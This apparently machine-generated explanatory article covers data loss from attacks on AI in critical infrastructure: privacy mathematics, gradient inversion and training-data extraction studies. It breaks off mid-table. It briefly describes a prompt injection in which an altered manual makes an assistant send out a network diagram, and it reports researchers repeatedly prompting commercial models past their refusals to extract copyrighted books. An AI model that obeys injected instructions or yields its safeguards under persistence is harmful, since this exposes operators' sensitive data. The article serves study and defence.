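# Loss of data through attacks on AI systems in critical infrastructure

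## AI systems in critical infrastructure and the data they hold

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as power grids, water supply, hospitals, railways and payment networks. Operators, the organisations that own or run these systems, use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict equipment faults, spot anomalies and search technical documents. This work requires records, many of them sensitive, which collect in and around the AI system. Someone who attacks the system may read, copy or destroy them.

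The most commonly cited US definition of critical infrastructure comes from a 2001 statute that is still in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the statute covers systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. US policy divides them into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead federal agency. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so the safety of its data depends largely on the choices of individual firms. The definition concerns systems that stop working and does not address secrecy. A water company whose network diagrams leak still delivers water that day, but the leak matters because someone could use the diagrams later.

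Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. Examples from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and door-access controls. According to NIST, all critical infrastructure contains OT.

A machine-learning model has two phases, training and inference. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of example records, called the training data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of records, which also count as training data. In inference, the trained model receives new input and returns a prediction, an alarm or a piece of text. The inference pipeline includes the prompt, any documents the software retrieves to go with it, the model, the tools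 the model can operate, the outputs and the logs. Training and inference leave data in different places, and an attacker can reach one of those places without reaching the others.

### Where AI runs in an industrial network

A fictional water utility with 40 pumping stations rents a predictive-maintenance model from an outside vendor to estimate when pumps will fail. The vendor trained the model on three years of the utility's readings and hosts it on its own cloud servers. The utility also runs an assistant in its offices that uses a large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text and writes replies to typed questions. The assistant looks up manuals and network diagrams before it answers.

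Engineers describe networks like this one with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business offices at the top. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), matched uses of AI to these levels. The last column of the table applies their matches to the water utility.

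| Purdue level | Equipment | Typical role of AI | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training | Pressure, flow and vibration sensors; pump motors |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads | A controller at each station |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, operator screens | Predictive models that flag early signs of a fault | Pump status and alarms on a screen |
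| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, which are databases of past readings | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators | Archive of readings from all 40 stations |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models, AI agents, analysis of OT data alongside IT data | The assistant; maintenance schedules |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, near the equipment. Language models typically work on the business networks at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data that staff have exported from lower levels. This split fits the agencies' view that language models, which can produce plausible falsehoods, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. However, business networks carry email and web browsing, and security staff usually rate them as easier to compromise than the OT network. Moving a diagram up to level 4 so that an assistant can read it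 therefore leaves the diagram more exposed to attackers.

A model's level describes its task, not where it runs. Predictive maintenance is a level 3 task, but the utility's model runs on a vendor's machines outside the utility's network. CISA and its partners also report that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function.

### From sensor to log

Suppose 40 pumping stations each record ten quantities once a minute. A sensor at station 17 measures a pressure of 4.2 bar. The station's controller uses the value to decide whether to start a second pump, then passes it to the SCADA system for display. The value is momentary until the historian stores it with a time stamp. At this rate, the historian accumulates about 630 million readings in three years.

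A transfer server at the edge of the OT network sends the readings to the vendor. The vendor stores them with the utility's maintenance records as training data, because the training algorithm has to match patterns in the readings to pumps that failed. The agencies' hypothetical example, a model meant to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, also requires both sensor readings and maintenance records. Training on this data produces a model file. The model then produces failure estimates from new readings, and the vendor logs both the readings and the estimates.

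The historian, the transfer server and the training store now all hold the pressure readings from station 17. Later readings also go into the inference log, and the readings used for training have left some trace in the model's parameters. Of these systems, the utility controls only the historian and the transfer server.

A technician at a utility might ask an AI assistant which controller operates the valve on pump 3 at station 17. Software searches an index of the utility's documents, retrieves a page of a manual and part of a network diagram, and adds them to the question. The language model receives all of this as its prompt and writes an answer. A log keeps the question, the retrieved pages and the answer so that staff can trace mistakes. The diagram is in the document store, the search index and the log, even though the model was not trained on it, and anyone who can get the assistant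 to retrieve it may be able to read it.

### Which data matter

The vendor's model holds mostly readings and the assistant mostly documents, and the two stay accurate for very different lengths of time. Engineering configuration data describes how a plant fits together, and includes network diagrams, logic diagrams, asset lists, schematics and the order in which operations run. In *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners judge that such information is unlikely to change in five years and may last 20 or more. One example they give is that address 1250 is a circuit breaker. An attacker who knows this knows which address to target, and one with enough such facts can write malware for a particular plant and test it in advance. The agencies liken this knowledge to a foothold inside a corporate network and say it calls for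 a comparable response. A utility can't make a leaked diagram obsolete as quickly as it can change a stolen password, because doing so could mean rewiring 40 pumping stations.

Process readings such as voltage, pressure, temperature and flow are more ephemeral, and a single old reading is of little use to a saboteur. In bulk, readings can still show what an organisation or its customers are doing and how a control system behaves, and meter readings can be personal data about a household. CISA and its partners warn that readings may stay accessible, or "stored (statistically)", for longer once they have been used to train a model. A model file is not an archive, and the agencies do not try to settle how much of any one reading someone could recover from it. Training on three years of readings also requires someone to keep them for that long.

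The UK National Cyber Security Centre (2025) uses a finer division for OT information, with five groups:

- design information, such as diagrams and configuration files
- business information, such as customer locations and supplier contracts
- identity and authorisation data, such as credentials and encryption keys
- operational data, such as sensor readings, system logs and the predictions that software derives from them
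- risk assessments, including the results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in

The predictive-maintenance model uses almost only operational data. The assistant could access data in every group if someone connects it to a shared drive without checking the contents. An old manual may contain a password, and a penetration-test report is close to a list of ways to break in.

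AI projects also tend to bring scattered records together, since a model needs a large and consistent data set and OT data usually sits in many places and formats. CISA and its partners note that centralising operational data creates a risk of its own, because attackers can use the collection to cause more precisely targeted physical effects. The UK National Cyber Security Centre uses the term "data aggregation risk" for the danger that pieces of information that are harmless apart can together support an attack. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, a compilation of US government terms, includes definitions of data aggregation based on the same idea. At the water utility, the readings show when demand peaks and the diagrams show which controller runs which pump. A person with both could work out which pump to stop and when stopping it would do the most harm.

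OT data were already poorly contained before operators built stores for AI. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to ask whether vendors, consultants and service technicians hold copies, and whether more copies sit in emails, laptops, corporate backups or the cloud. Attackers frequently get all the OT data they need without entering the protected OT network. A single guarded store might well be safer than many forgotten copies. The UK National Cyber Security Centre wants operators to compile a single, continually updated record of their OT because, it says, they cannot design good defences without one, but it warns that the record will be a high-value target. Gathering data in one place is therefore not a mistake in itself. But a new store for AI rarely replaces the old copies, so the operator has one more place to guard, and it holds more data than any of the others.

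### What counts as data loss

Data loss covers two kinds of harm. In exposure, someone obtains data they are not entitled to. In destruction or lockout, the operator no longer has the data or cannot access it. NIST's online glossary defines *data loss* only as exposure, through theft or leakage. The National Security Archive prints that definition next to a broader one that includes accidental deletion and forgetting where the data is. The broader sense suits infrastructure better, because an operator that cannot access its records may be unable to restart a plant even if no outsider has read them.

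Corruption is a different harm, in which the data stays where it was but is wrong. Specialists call training data poisoned when an attacker has corrupted it so that a model learns something false. *Personal data breaches* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Board, makes nearly the same distinctions for personal data: disclosure is a confidentiality breach, alteration is an integrity breach, and destruction or loss of access is an availability breach. The US definition that CISA and its partners adopt from NIST instead puts destruction under integrity, together with improper modification. In practice, the operator's position afterwards determines which category a case falls into, as three incidents at the water utility show.

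Suppose first that an intruder copies the vendor's store of sensor readings. This is exposure, and the utility may not notice it for months because the original data is still in place, the model still works and no pump stops. European rules on personal data breaches would probably not apply because pump pressures identify nobody, but they would apply if the store held household meter readings.

Suppose that ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment, locks the model file, and the vendor has no backup. The utility has lost the model even if nobody outside has read it. If the training readings survive, the vendor can train a replacement, but that takes some weeks, during which pump failures go unpredicted. If the ransomware also locked the readings, the utility loses three years of history. A backup would reduce the harm but not remove it. The EDPB describes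 a hospital where an attacker encrypted much of the data without copying it. Staff could restore the files from a backup within a few days, but the hospital postponed or cancelled operations in the meantime, and the board says the hospital must report the breach to both the regulator and the patients. The hospital could rule out theft only because it had logs of everything that left its network. An operator without such logs cannot tell whether the attacker also copied the data.

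In the last incident, an attacker makes the sensor at station 17 report 4.2 bar when the true pressure is 2.1 bar. This counts as corruption rather than data loss, because no one has learned anything secret and the utility still has a reading. A model that learns from many such false readings may miss a failing pump, so the consequences can be worse than those of a theft.

Data corruption and data loss can overlap. If the attacker overwrites the only true reading with a false one, the utility loses the true reading. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that an operator that recovers its files after a ransomware attack may not know whether encryption was the only change the intruder made. Corruption can also cause data loss by exposing data. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. An attacker could use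 an altered manual to make the utility's assistant send a network diagram to an outsider.

### Data loss among the official AI risks

In December 2023 CISA issued a preliminary set of three categories for AI risk to critical infrastructure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office of how federal agencies had assessed those risks, describes them as follows:

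- **Attacks using AI:** someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical or cyber attack, for example to trick staff into giving up sensitive information.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems:** someone attacks the AI that supports the infrastructure.
- **Failures in AI design and implementation:** faults in planning, building or running the AI make it malfunction.

Theft or destruction of the data in an AI system belongs under attacks targeting AI systems, though the category's wording brings a different kind of attack to mind. GAO's example is an attacker who manipulates an AI system into acting harmfully, which is closer to the falsified pressure reading than to the copied archive. The later guidance from CISA and its partners has a similar emphasis. Its table of impacts from cyber attacks on AI in OT lists lost availability, safety risks, financial and reputational damage and the compromise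 of further systems, but not exposed data, which comes up separately in advice on handling OT data. This emphasis is understandable in documents about machinery that can hurt people, but a reader who relied only on the categories could overlook data loss.

A single theft of an AI system's data can involve all three categories. A thief might use a language model to write an email that tricks a vendor's employee into handing over a password, then find the training store open to every employee because someone configured it badly.

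The same is true outside the water sector. The Congressional Research Service describes critical infrastructure as a set of interconnected and interdependent systems, in which an attack on a company can put the wider system at risk even if that company falls outside the legal definition. Operational technology (OT) networks used to be separate from the internet, but the UK National Cyber Security Centre observes that they now connect to office systems, vendors and cloud services. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says these connections are multiplying through remote access, third-party support and data sharing.

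AI adds shared suppliers to these links. The vendor that predicts pump failures for the water utility could sell the same service to a power station and a hospital, store all three customers' readings with one cloud provider, and build each customer's model from the same base model. An intruder who broke into the vendor's storage would get data from three sectors. A flaw in the base model would be present in all three models. If the vendor trains one model on all the customers' readings, one customer's queries might reveal information about another customer's plant.

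When organisations are connected through shared networks or vendors, a small one can pose as much risk as a large one. The Australian Signals Directorate says that for someone trying to get into a transmission company's network, a connection from a 5-megawatt solar farm is as critical as one from a 2-gigawatt power station. Similarly, a login stolen from a vendor's smallest customer might expose other customers' data if the vendor has not kept it separate. This reasoning is based on how the networks connect and does not show how often leaks have actually spread from one sector to another.

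## What mathematics says a model can reveal about its training data

A training algorithm takes in records and returns parameters, so a change in the records can change the parameters. An attacker tries to work backwards from the parameters to the records. Suppose the water utility's vendor builds a model with one parameter, the average of 1,000 pressure readings from station 17. An attacker who sees only the average learns the typical pressure but very little about any one reading. If the attacker already has 999 of the readings, they can multiply the average by 1,000 and subtract the sum of those 999 to get the last reading exactly. How much an attacker can learn from a model therefore depends partly on what they already know. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts attacks on training data into a common mathematical form, uses a model of this kind, a plain sum,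 in several of its proofs.

Real models have thousands or billions of parameters, so they can fit individual records as well as the overall pattern. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025), a sceptical review, attributes successful reconstruction largely to this memorisation. Memorisation is worst in overfitted models, which match their training examples closely but do badly on new data. But the review quotes earlier experiments in which memorisation began early in training and stopping sooner did not prevent it. Good performance on new data is therefore only weak evidence that a model holds no records.

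### What an attacker can try to infer

The literature separates attacks by what the attacker wants to know.

| Attack | What the attacker tries to learn | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | Whether the vendor trained on readings from the night a main burst |
| Property inference | A general fact about the training set | The hours at which the pumps usually run |
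| Model inversion | Features of the training data, worked out from the model's outputs | The vibration typical of a pump about to fail |
| Training data extraction | The records themselves, reproduced by the model | A password in an old manual, if someone fine-tuned the assistant on it |

Salem and colleagues define each attack as a game. In the membership game, a referee draws a training set, trains a model on it and tosses a coin. The referee then picks a record from the training set on heads, or a fresh record from the same source on tails. The attacker receives the model and the chosen record and guesses how the coin landed. A blind guess is right half the time, so any success above that comes from the model. In their model inversion game, the attacker receives part of a record and tries to work out the rest. The record can come from the wider population, so a successful attacker may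 learn about a pump that was never in the training data. Salem and colleagues leave open whether that counts as a privacy loss.

A membership test has a true-positive rate, the share of training records that the attacker labels as members, and a false-positive rate, the share of other records that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Overall accuracy can hide a serious leak. If an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members correctly flags ten members and nothing else, its accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than guessing, but the attacker can be sure about those ten.

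It is often no secret which records a utility's model was trained on. Anyone who knows that the vendor used every reading from three years knows that each of those readings was included. Membership in the training data matters more for a hospital model trained only on patients with one disease, because it reveals the diagnosis. The membership test is still central to the theory, because an attacker who could extract a record from a model could also tell that the record had been in the training data. A limit on the strongest possible membership test therefore limits extraction too.

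### How differential privacy limits an attacker

Differential privacy provides such a limit. It is a condition on the training algorithm, which has to add some randomness to its work. Let M be the algorithm, and let S and S′ be two data sets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible models,

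Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

When epsilon (ε) is close to zero, training produces any given model with almost the same probability whether or not the data includes a particular record. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that fails.

The limit on an attacker follows in one step. Anyone who inspects a model and answers "member" or "not member" has in effect sorted all possible models into two sets. Let E be the set that gets the answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability that the model falls in E is the true-positive rate. If the record was absent, the probability of the same event is the false-positive rate. Substituting both into the definition gives

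true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The bound in *That which we call private* (2019) holds whatever method the attacker uses, and even if the attacker knows every other record in the training data.

If epsilon is 1 and delta is 0, e^ε is about 2.72. An attacker who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 non-members can then identify at most 0.27% of the members, compared with 0.1% by random guessing. At a false-positive rate of 50%, the formula gives a value above 100%, which is not a useful limit. Applying the definition to the answer "not member" gives a tighter limit of about 82%.

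The same ratio limits how much seeing the model can change an attacker's belief that a record was in the training data. Suppose the attacker starts out 10% sure, which is odds of 1 to 9. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. When ε is 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of about 23%. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the general formula.

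That calculation requires a delta of zero. An algorithm that publishes one person's record in full with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of one in a million. But anyone who sees the published record is certain that it was in the data. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) explains that a positive delta can therefore leave no limit on how sure an attacker may be after a positive result. The limit on the true-positive rate still applies and keeps such events rare.

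*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from membership to reconstruction. In its simplest form, the result is that an attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε times the chance without the model, plus δ. Suppose one document in the training data contains a random four-digit door code for a pumping station. A blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with the model succeeds at most 2.7 times in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the code appears in only one record.

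Developers of large neural networks often accept an epsilon as high as 10, at which the formula allows a worst-case attacker to be right more than 99% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues attribute much of this apparent danger to loose conversions from epsilon to risk, and they cite tests in which values above 10 still prevented practical reconstruction. Under a standard analysis, the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with an epsilon of 10.6, could raise an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute by over 99 percentage points. Their analysis lowers that limit to 52 points, which is a much better guarantee but still a weak one for an operator who has to plan for the worst case.

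### Thirty records from one pumping station

The definition compares data sets that differ by one record, but an event at a pumping station leaves many. Removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. These factors multiply, so removing k records changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(kε). The guarantee for a group of k records, which researchers call group privacy, therefore has an epsilon k times as large.

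Suppose the vendor trains with an epsilon of 0.5 per record. For a single record, the attacker's 10% belief can rise to at most 15.5%. For 30 records from station 17, epsilon is 15 and e^15 is about 3.3 million. The 10% belief can then rise to 99.9997%, and an attack with a false alarm rate of one in 3.3 million could catch every member. Delta also grows, from one in a million to roughly 5 for this group, according to the formula in *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021). Because no probability exceeds 1, a delta that large means the guarantee no longer limits what the attacker can learn about the group.

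Thirty records is a small group. Station 17 produces ten readings a minute, so thirty records cover three minutes if each reading is a record, or a month if each record summarises a day. To hide a pump failure or a shutdown for repairs, a utility has to hide every reading the event affected.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) measures privacy by how hard it is to tell apart two bell curves whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart. For a group of k records the distance becomes k times μ, and in general no better bound exists, so the weaker guarantee for groups is not just the result of a loose proof. If μ is 0.5, the curves overlap heavily for a single record but hardly at all for a group of 30, where the distance is 15.

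However, an algorithm can limit what an attacker learns even without a differential privacy guarantee. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) describes an algorithm that is not differentially private for any finite epsilon, yet an attacker guessing whether a record was in the training set is right at most two times in three. The proof assumes the attacker knows only that the training set is a random half of a larger pool of records. This assumption is harder to justify for sensor data, because nearby readings are related. The pressure at 10:01 is usually close to the pressure at 10:00, so someone with a few leaked readings can often estimate the ones around them.

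The vendor can instead choose a larger privacy unit, which is the data that the definition adds or removes in one step. Kulynych and colleagues note that the unit has to include all the data with information about what the vendor wants to protect. To keep a total epsilon of 1 for 30 readings, the vendor could give each reading an epsilon of only 0.033. For everything station 17 recorded in three years, almost 16 million readings, the epsilon per reading would be about 0.00000006. Making the whole station the unit would avoid dividing epsilon among readings, but the utility has only 40 stations, so noise that hides any one of them would also hide much of what the model needs to learn.

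### When the secret belongs to the facility

Differential privacy suits a hospital that wants to publish how common a disease is without revealing who has it. An infrastructure operator often needs to hide the general pattern rather than the individual record. Knowing that a pump started at 3:12 one morning is of little use to anyone, but someone planning sabotage would want to know when the pumps usually run.

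Suppose the training data contains 10,000 pump starts at station 17, of which 6,200 fall between two and five in the morning. The vendor adds random noise to the night-time count and releases the result. A standard choice is Laplace noise, which is symmetrical around zero and has a typical size of 1/ε. Adding or removing one start shifts the count by at most one, which changes the probability of any released value by a factor of at most e^ε, so the release satisfies the definition of differential privacy with a delta of 0. At an epsilon of 1, the released number is within five of the true count more than 99% of the time. An attacker can't tell with any confidence whether a particular start is in the data, but differential privacy doesn't hide the pumping schedule. The attacker can still learn that 62% of starts happen at night, to within 0.05 percentage points.

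More data makes the schedule easier to see, because the count grows while the noise stays the same size. Salem and colleagues use a similar noisy sum to prove the general result that differential privacy does not imply protection against property inference. In *QuanText*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) give the same intuition for noise added to individual records, which usually averages to zero and so largely cancels out over a whole data set.

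Domingo-Ferrer concludes that property inference poses little privacy risk, because a fact about a whole training set rarely reveals anything about one person in it. That is reasonable for people, but the review makes an exception for federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends only model updates. If a phone holds only its owner's health measurements, a general property of that data is a fact about the owner. The same reasoning normally applies to an operator, because all of a utility's data describes that one utility.

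Official advice could mislead an operator about what differential privacy protects. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies for readers including infrastructure operators, recommends differential privacy among other techniques. It describes a trade-off between accuracy and protection from membership inference, but an operator who accepts the loss of accuracy could still have an exposed schedule.

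Differential privacy can protect some of what operators hold. If the privacy unit is a household, it limits what a model reveals about any one customer's meter readings. It can also protect a facility's secret if the facility is one of many. Suppose a vendor trains one model on data from 500 utilities and treats each utility's entire data set as the privacy unit. By group privacy, the guarantee then also limits what an attacker can learn about one utility's schedule, but with epsilon doubled, because replacing the utility's data with data that shows a different schedule takes two steps, a removal and an addition. The guarantee doesn't cover habits that all 500 utilities share, which an attacker could learn from the other 499. This protection depends on having many utilities, so it doesn't work for a model trained on only one.

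Other definitions let the data holder specify what must stay secret. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) uses one called distribution privacy. The operator lists pairs of situations that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as 62% or 52% of pump starts happening at night. Any output must be nearly as likely in one situation as in the other. Distribution privacy is part of a broader framework called Pufferfish privacy, which also includes differential privacy as a special case (*Pufferfish Privacy*, 2022). *Attribute Privacy* (2020) adds a distinction between a fact about one data set and a fact about the process that produced it. For the utility, the first is the share of night-time starts over the past three years, and the second is the operating rule behind that share. The rule is probably more useful to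 a saboteur, since it also predicts next year's starts.

This protection requires far more noise. With 10,000 pump starts, the two situations differ by 1,000 night-time starts. At an epsilon of 1, Chen and Ohrimenko's method adds noise with a typical size of 1,000, compared with 1 for hiding a single start. The released share would be wrong by ten percentage points on average.

Whether an operator can accept that depends on what the model is for. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) points out that no useful model can hide every property of its data, but that the confidential properties are usually few and often unrelated to the model's purpose. That seems plausible for an assistant that answers questions about manuals. It is doubtful for predictive maintenance, because wear depends on how often and how long a pump runs, so the pumping schedule is part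 of what the model has to learn.

Correlated data makes the secret harder to remove. If the vendor deleted the night-time starts, electricity use might still show when the pumps ran. Wang and colleagues therefore use a measure called Statistic Maximal Leakage. Capping it limits the attacker's chance of guessing a specified secret by any route, including through correlations. If ten schedules are equally likely, a leakage limit of 1 keeps the chance of a correct guess below about 27%, compared with 10% for a blind guess. Their method for text changes the mix of topics and attitudes in a data set and has a language model rewrite each document to fit. Under idealised conditions, it satisfies such a limit. The rewriting can turn a positive message about climate policy into a negative one, which might be acceptable in social media posts but would make a maintenance log false.

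All of these definitions also require more from the operator than differential privacy does, because someone who knows the plant has to list the secrets and the plausible alternatives in advance. A secret that nobody lists may get no protection.

### What a training update gives away

Data can also leak during training. Suppose the utility joins a federated learning scheme to avoid handing over its readings. The readings stay on its own computers, and it sends the vendor's server only gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly.

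For one record passing through one linear layer, the gradient contains the record. A unit in such a layer multiplies the inputs x by weights w and adds a number b, called the bias, so its output is y = w·x + b. Let L be the model's error. By the chain rule of calculus,

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) × x

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y

Dividing the first line by the second cancels ∂L/∂y and leaves x. The only requirement is that the bias gradient is not zero.

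Suppose the record is a pressure of 4.2 bar, a flow of 30 litres a second and a vibration of 1.5 millimetres a second, and that ∂L/∂y is −0.5. The utility sends weight gradients of −2.1, −15 and −0.75 and a bias gradient of −0.5. The server can recover 4.2, 30 and 1.5 by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient, without any other information about the utility.

*Inverting Gradients* (2020) proves that the division recovers the input to a fully connected layer, the standard kind of linear layer, anywhere in the network. The input to a deep layer is a processed version of the record, so the attacker still has to undo the earlier layers.

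Sites usually train on batches of records and send the average gradient, so the division returns a weighted average of the inputs instead of an exact record. Each record's weight is its ∂L/∂y. If one record has a pressure of 4.2 bar and a weight of −0.5, and another has 2.1 bar and a weight of −0.1, the server gets 3.85 bar, which matches neither. This blurring protects a person's medical record, but it may protect a utility less, because an average of a site's readings can itself reveal how the site runs.

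Batching also protects less against a dishonest server. Many networks use units that respond only when their input passes a threshold, and records that don't activate a unit contribute nothing to its gradient. If exactly one record in the batch activates a unit, the division is exact again. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server can arrange this by choosing biases that set the thresholds so that different records activate different units. Earlier attacks of this type often needed an extra layer, which the sites might notice, and worked best with about four times as many units as records. The ARES attack uses the model's existing layers. By contrast, attackers who only observe honest training usually need batches of fewer than 64 records.

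Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of all the sites' updates to the server, makes individual records even harder to recover. If 50 utilities each train on 100 records, the server gets one combined gradient for all 5,000. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) derives an upper bound on the leakage that is inversely proportional to the number of participants and proportional to the number of training rounds, so doubling both leaves the bound unchanged. A dishonest server can also get around the protocol by sending each site different parameters, chosen so that the sites' contributions stay separate in the sum. Gong and colleagues point out that an intruder who breaks into the server for a while can do this too, not only the company that runs it.

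These attacks all require access to the gradients. Domingo-Ferrer notes that someone who sees only a finished model can't use them, which confines them to federated and similar training. The utility's current vendor already stores the raw readings, so an intruder there could copy them directly.

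## Experiments that recover data from trained models or copy the models

Mathematical limits hold for any attacker, however well equipped, while experiments show how far particular attackers have got with particular models. The recent experiments closest to the case of a water utility used data from medical records and electricity meters rather than pumps or turbines, so their results apply to a predictive-maintenance model only by analogy.

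### Medical notes

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an existing general-purpose language model, on 378,035 clinical notes and then tested what an outsider could extract from it. The notes covered 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices in the United States and still contained the names. The simulated attacker could only send prompts and read the replies.

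For each patient, the team put some facts into a prompt and had the model write a clinical note. They then looked for runs of at least 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appeared in the patient's real notes. When the prompt held only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, 4.8% of the generated text matched. An appointment reminder may contain the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice location. When the prompt held these details, 95.9% of the generated notes included at least one matching run, and those notes matched text from an average of 2.8 of the patient's real notes. The team generated only one note per patient at each level of knowledge, so an attacker with access to such a model would spend very little.

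A generated note can also reveal a diagnosis without repeating any real note word for word, which is a form of model inversion. Ronaghi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, check each generated note for six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, abortion and depression. The score is the chance that a random patient with the diagnosis ranks above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. They also ran the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. The table gives averages over the six diagnoses.

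| What the attacker knows | Score for patients in the training data | Gain over similar patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The above and the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The above and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, provider, practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

With public facts alone, the model did no better on patients in its training data than on other people. With the appointment details, it clearly used the notes, and the score reached 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion, a gain of about 0.3 each.

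The team chose conditions that favour leakage. Every patient in the training data had at least one of the six diagnoses, and the model was not trained further to behave like a chatbot. Such training might suppress the copying, but Ronaghi and colleagues note that it could also make a model more responsive to requests for private facts.

Counting matching text also overstates the harm. With the appointment details, 36% of the matching tokens came from templates, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient did not have. A utility's maintenance log probably also contains many stock phrases, such as "no fault found", that reveal nothing when a model reproduces them.

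Other inversion experiments targeted data less like an operator's. Domingo-Ferrer cites attacks on face-recognition models among the successful reconstructions. A maintenance model returns failure estimates rather than identities, so those results are weak evidence of what an attacker could recover from it.

### Names and whole books

An operator might fine-tune a model on documents that contain names the model never needs to output. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues tested this case in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), using 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They trained several small models to write a patient's follow-up plan, a task in which names appear only in the input. The simulated attacker had the 50 tokens of real text before a name and asked the model to continue.

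Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, completed one name correctly before fine-tuning, when it had never seen the summaries, and one after. When the attacker added the first letter of the name, the model made 25 correct completions before fine-tuning and 91 after, though both counts came from only 15 different names. A looser test counted any name that occurred somewhere in the hospital's data. It found 9,638 matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 after, so most of the matches can't be evidence of a leak. Many patients presumably share common names, and others may be named in the prompt itself.

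*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) objects to extraction studies in general because a model can reproduce training text without having memorized it. In one comparison, capable models reproduced training text and similar text from outside the training data at essentially the same rate, because they were copying words already in the prompt. The paper proposes measuring how likely a model is to produce comparable text it never trained on, and counting an extraction only when the model is more likely than that to produce the training text.

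Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more, with access only to the models' replies. They measured the share of the book that the models reproduced almost word for word, counting only long continuous passages because these are less likely to match by coincidence. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the team needed 258 attempts to get past Claude's safeguards and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most runs recovered no more than 10% of the book.

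Those tests took place in August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced the four. Ahmed and colleagues also describe earlier work on this approach. Carlini and colleagues studied extraction from language models in 2021, and in 2023 Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to get ChatGPT to output training text. The safeguards of commercial services have failed more than once. The book results show that large models can store long texts, but famous novels exist online in many copies and quotations. The results don't show that models would store a private document that appeared only once in their training data, as might be the case with a utility's pump manual.

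### Electricity customers in a load forecast

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, became a standard privacy test after Shokri and colleagues described it in 2017. Most strong versions use shadow models, which the attacker trains to resemble the target model. The attacker includes the record in the training data of some shadow models but not others, then checks which group's errors on the record are closer to the target's.

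In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) applied such attacks to models that predict electricity use. Their data came from 370 Portuguese electricity customers. For each run, they selected 100 customers and trained the target model on 20 of them. Each record consisted of 100 hourly readings and the 20 that followed. The attacker could query the model, knew how it had been trained and used 64 shadow models. The team ran the same test on recordings of patients' brain activity (EEG).

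The table gives the best result among several attacks on N-HiTS, the more accurate of the two forecasting models. The figures for single records are for a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 records outside the training data, and those for whole customers or patients are for a limit of zero.

| Data | Whose data trained the shadow models | Single records identified | Customers or patients identified |
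|---|---|---|---|
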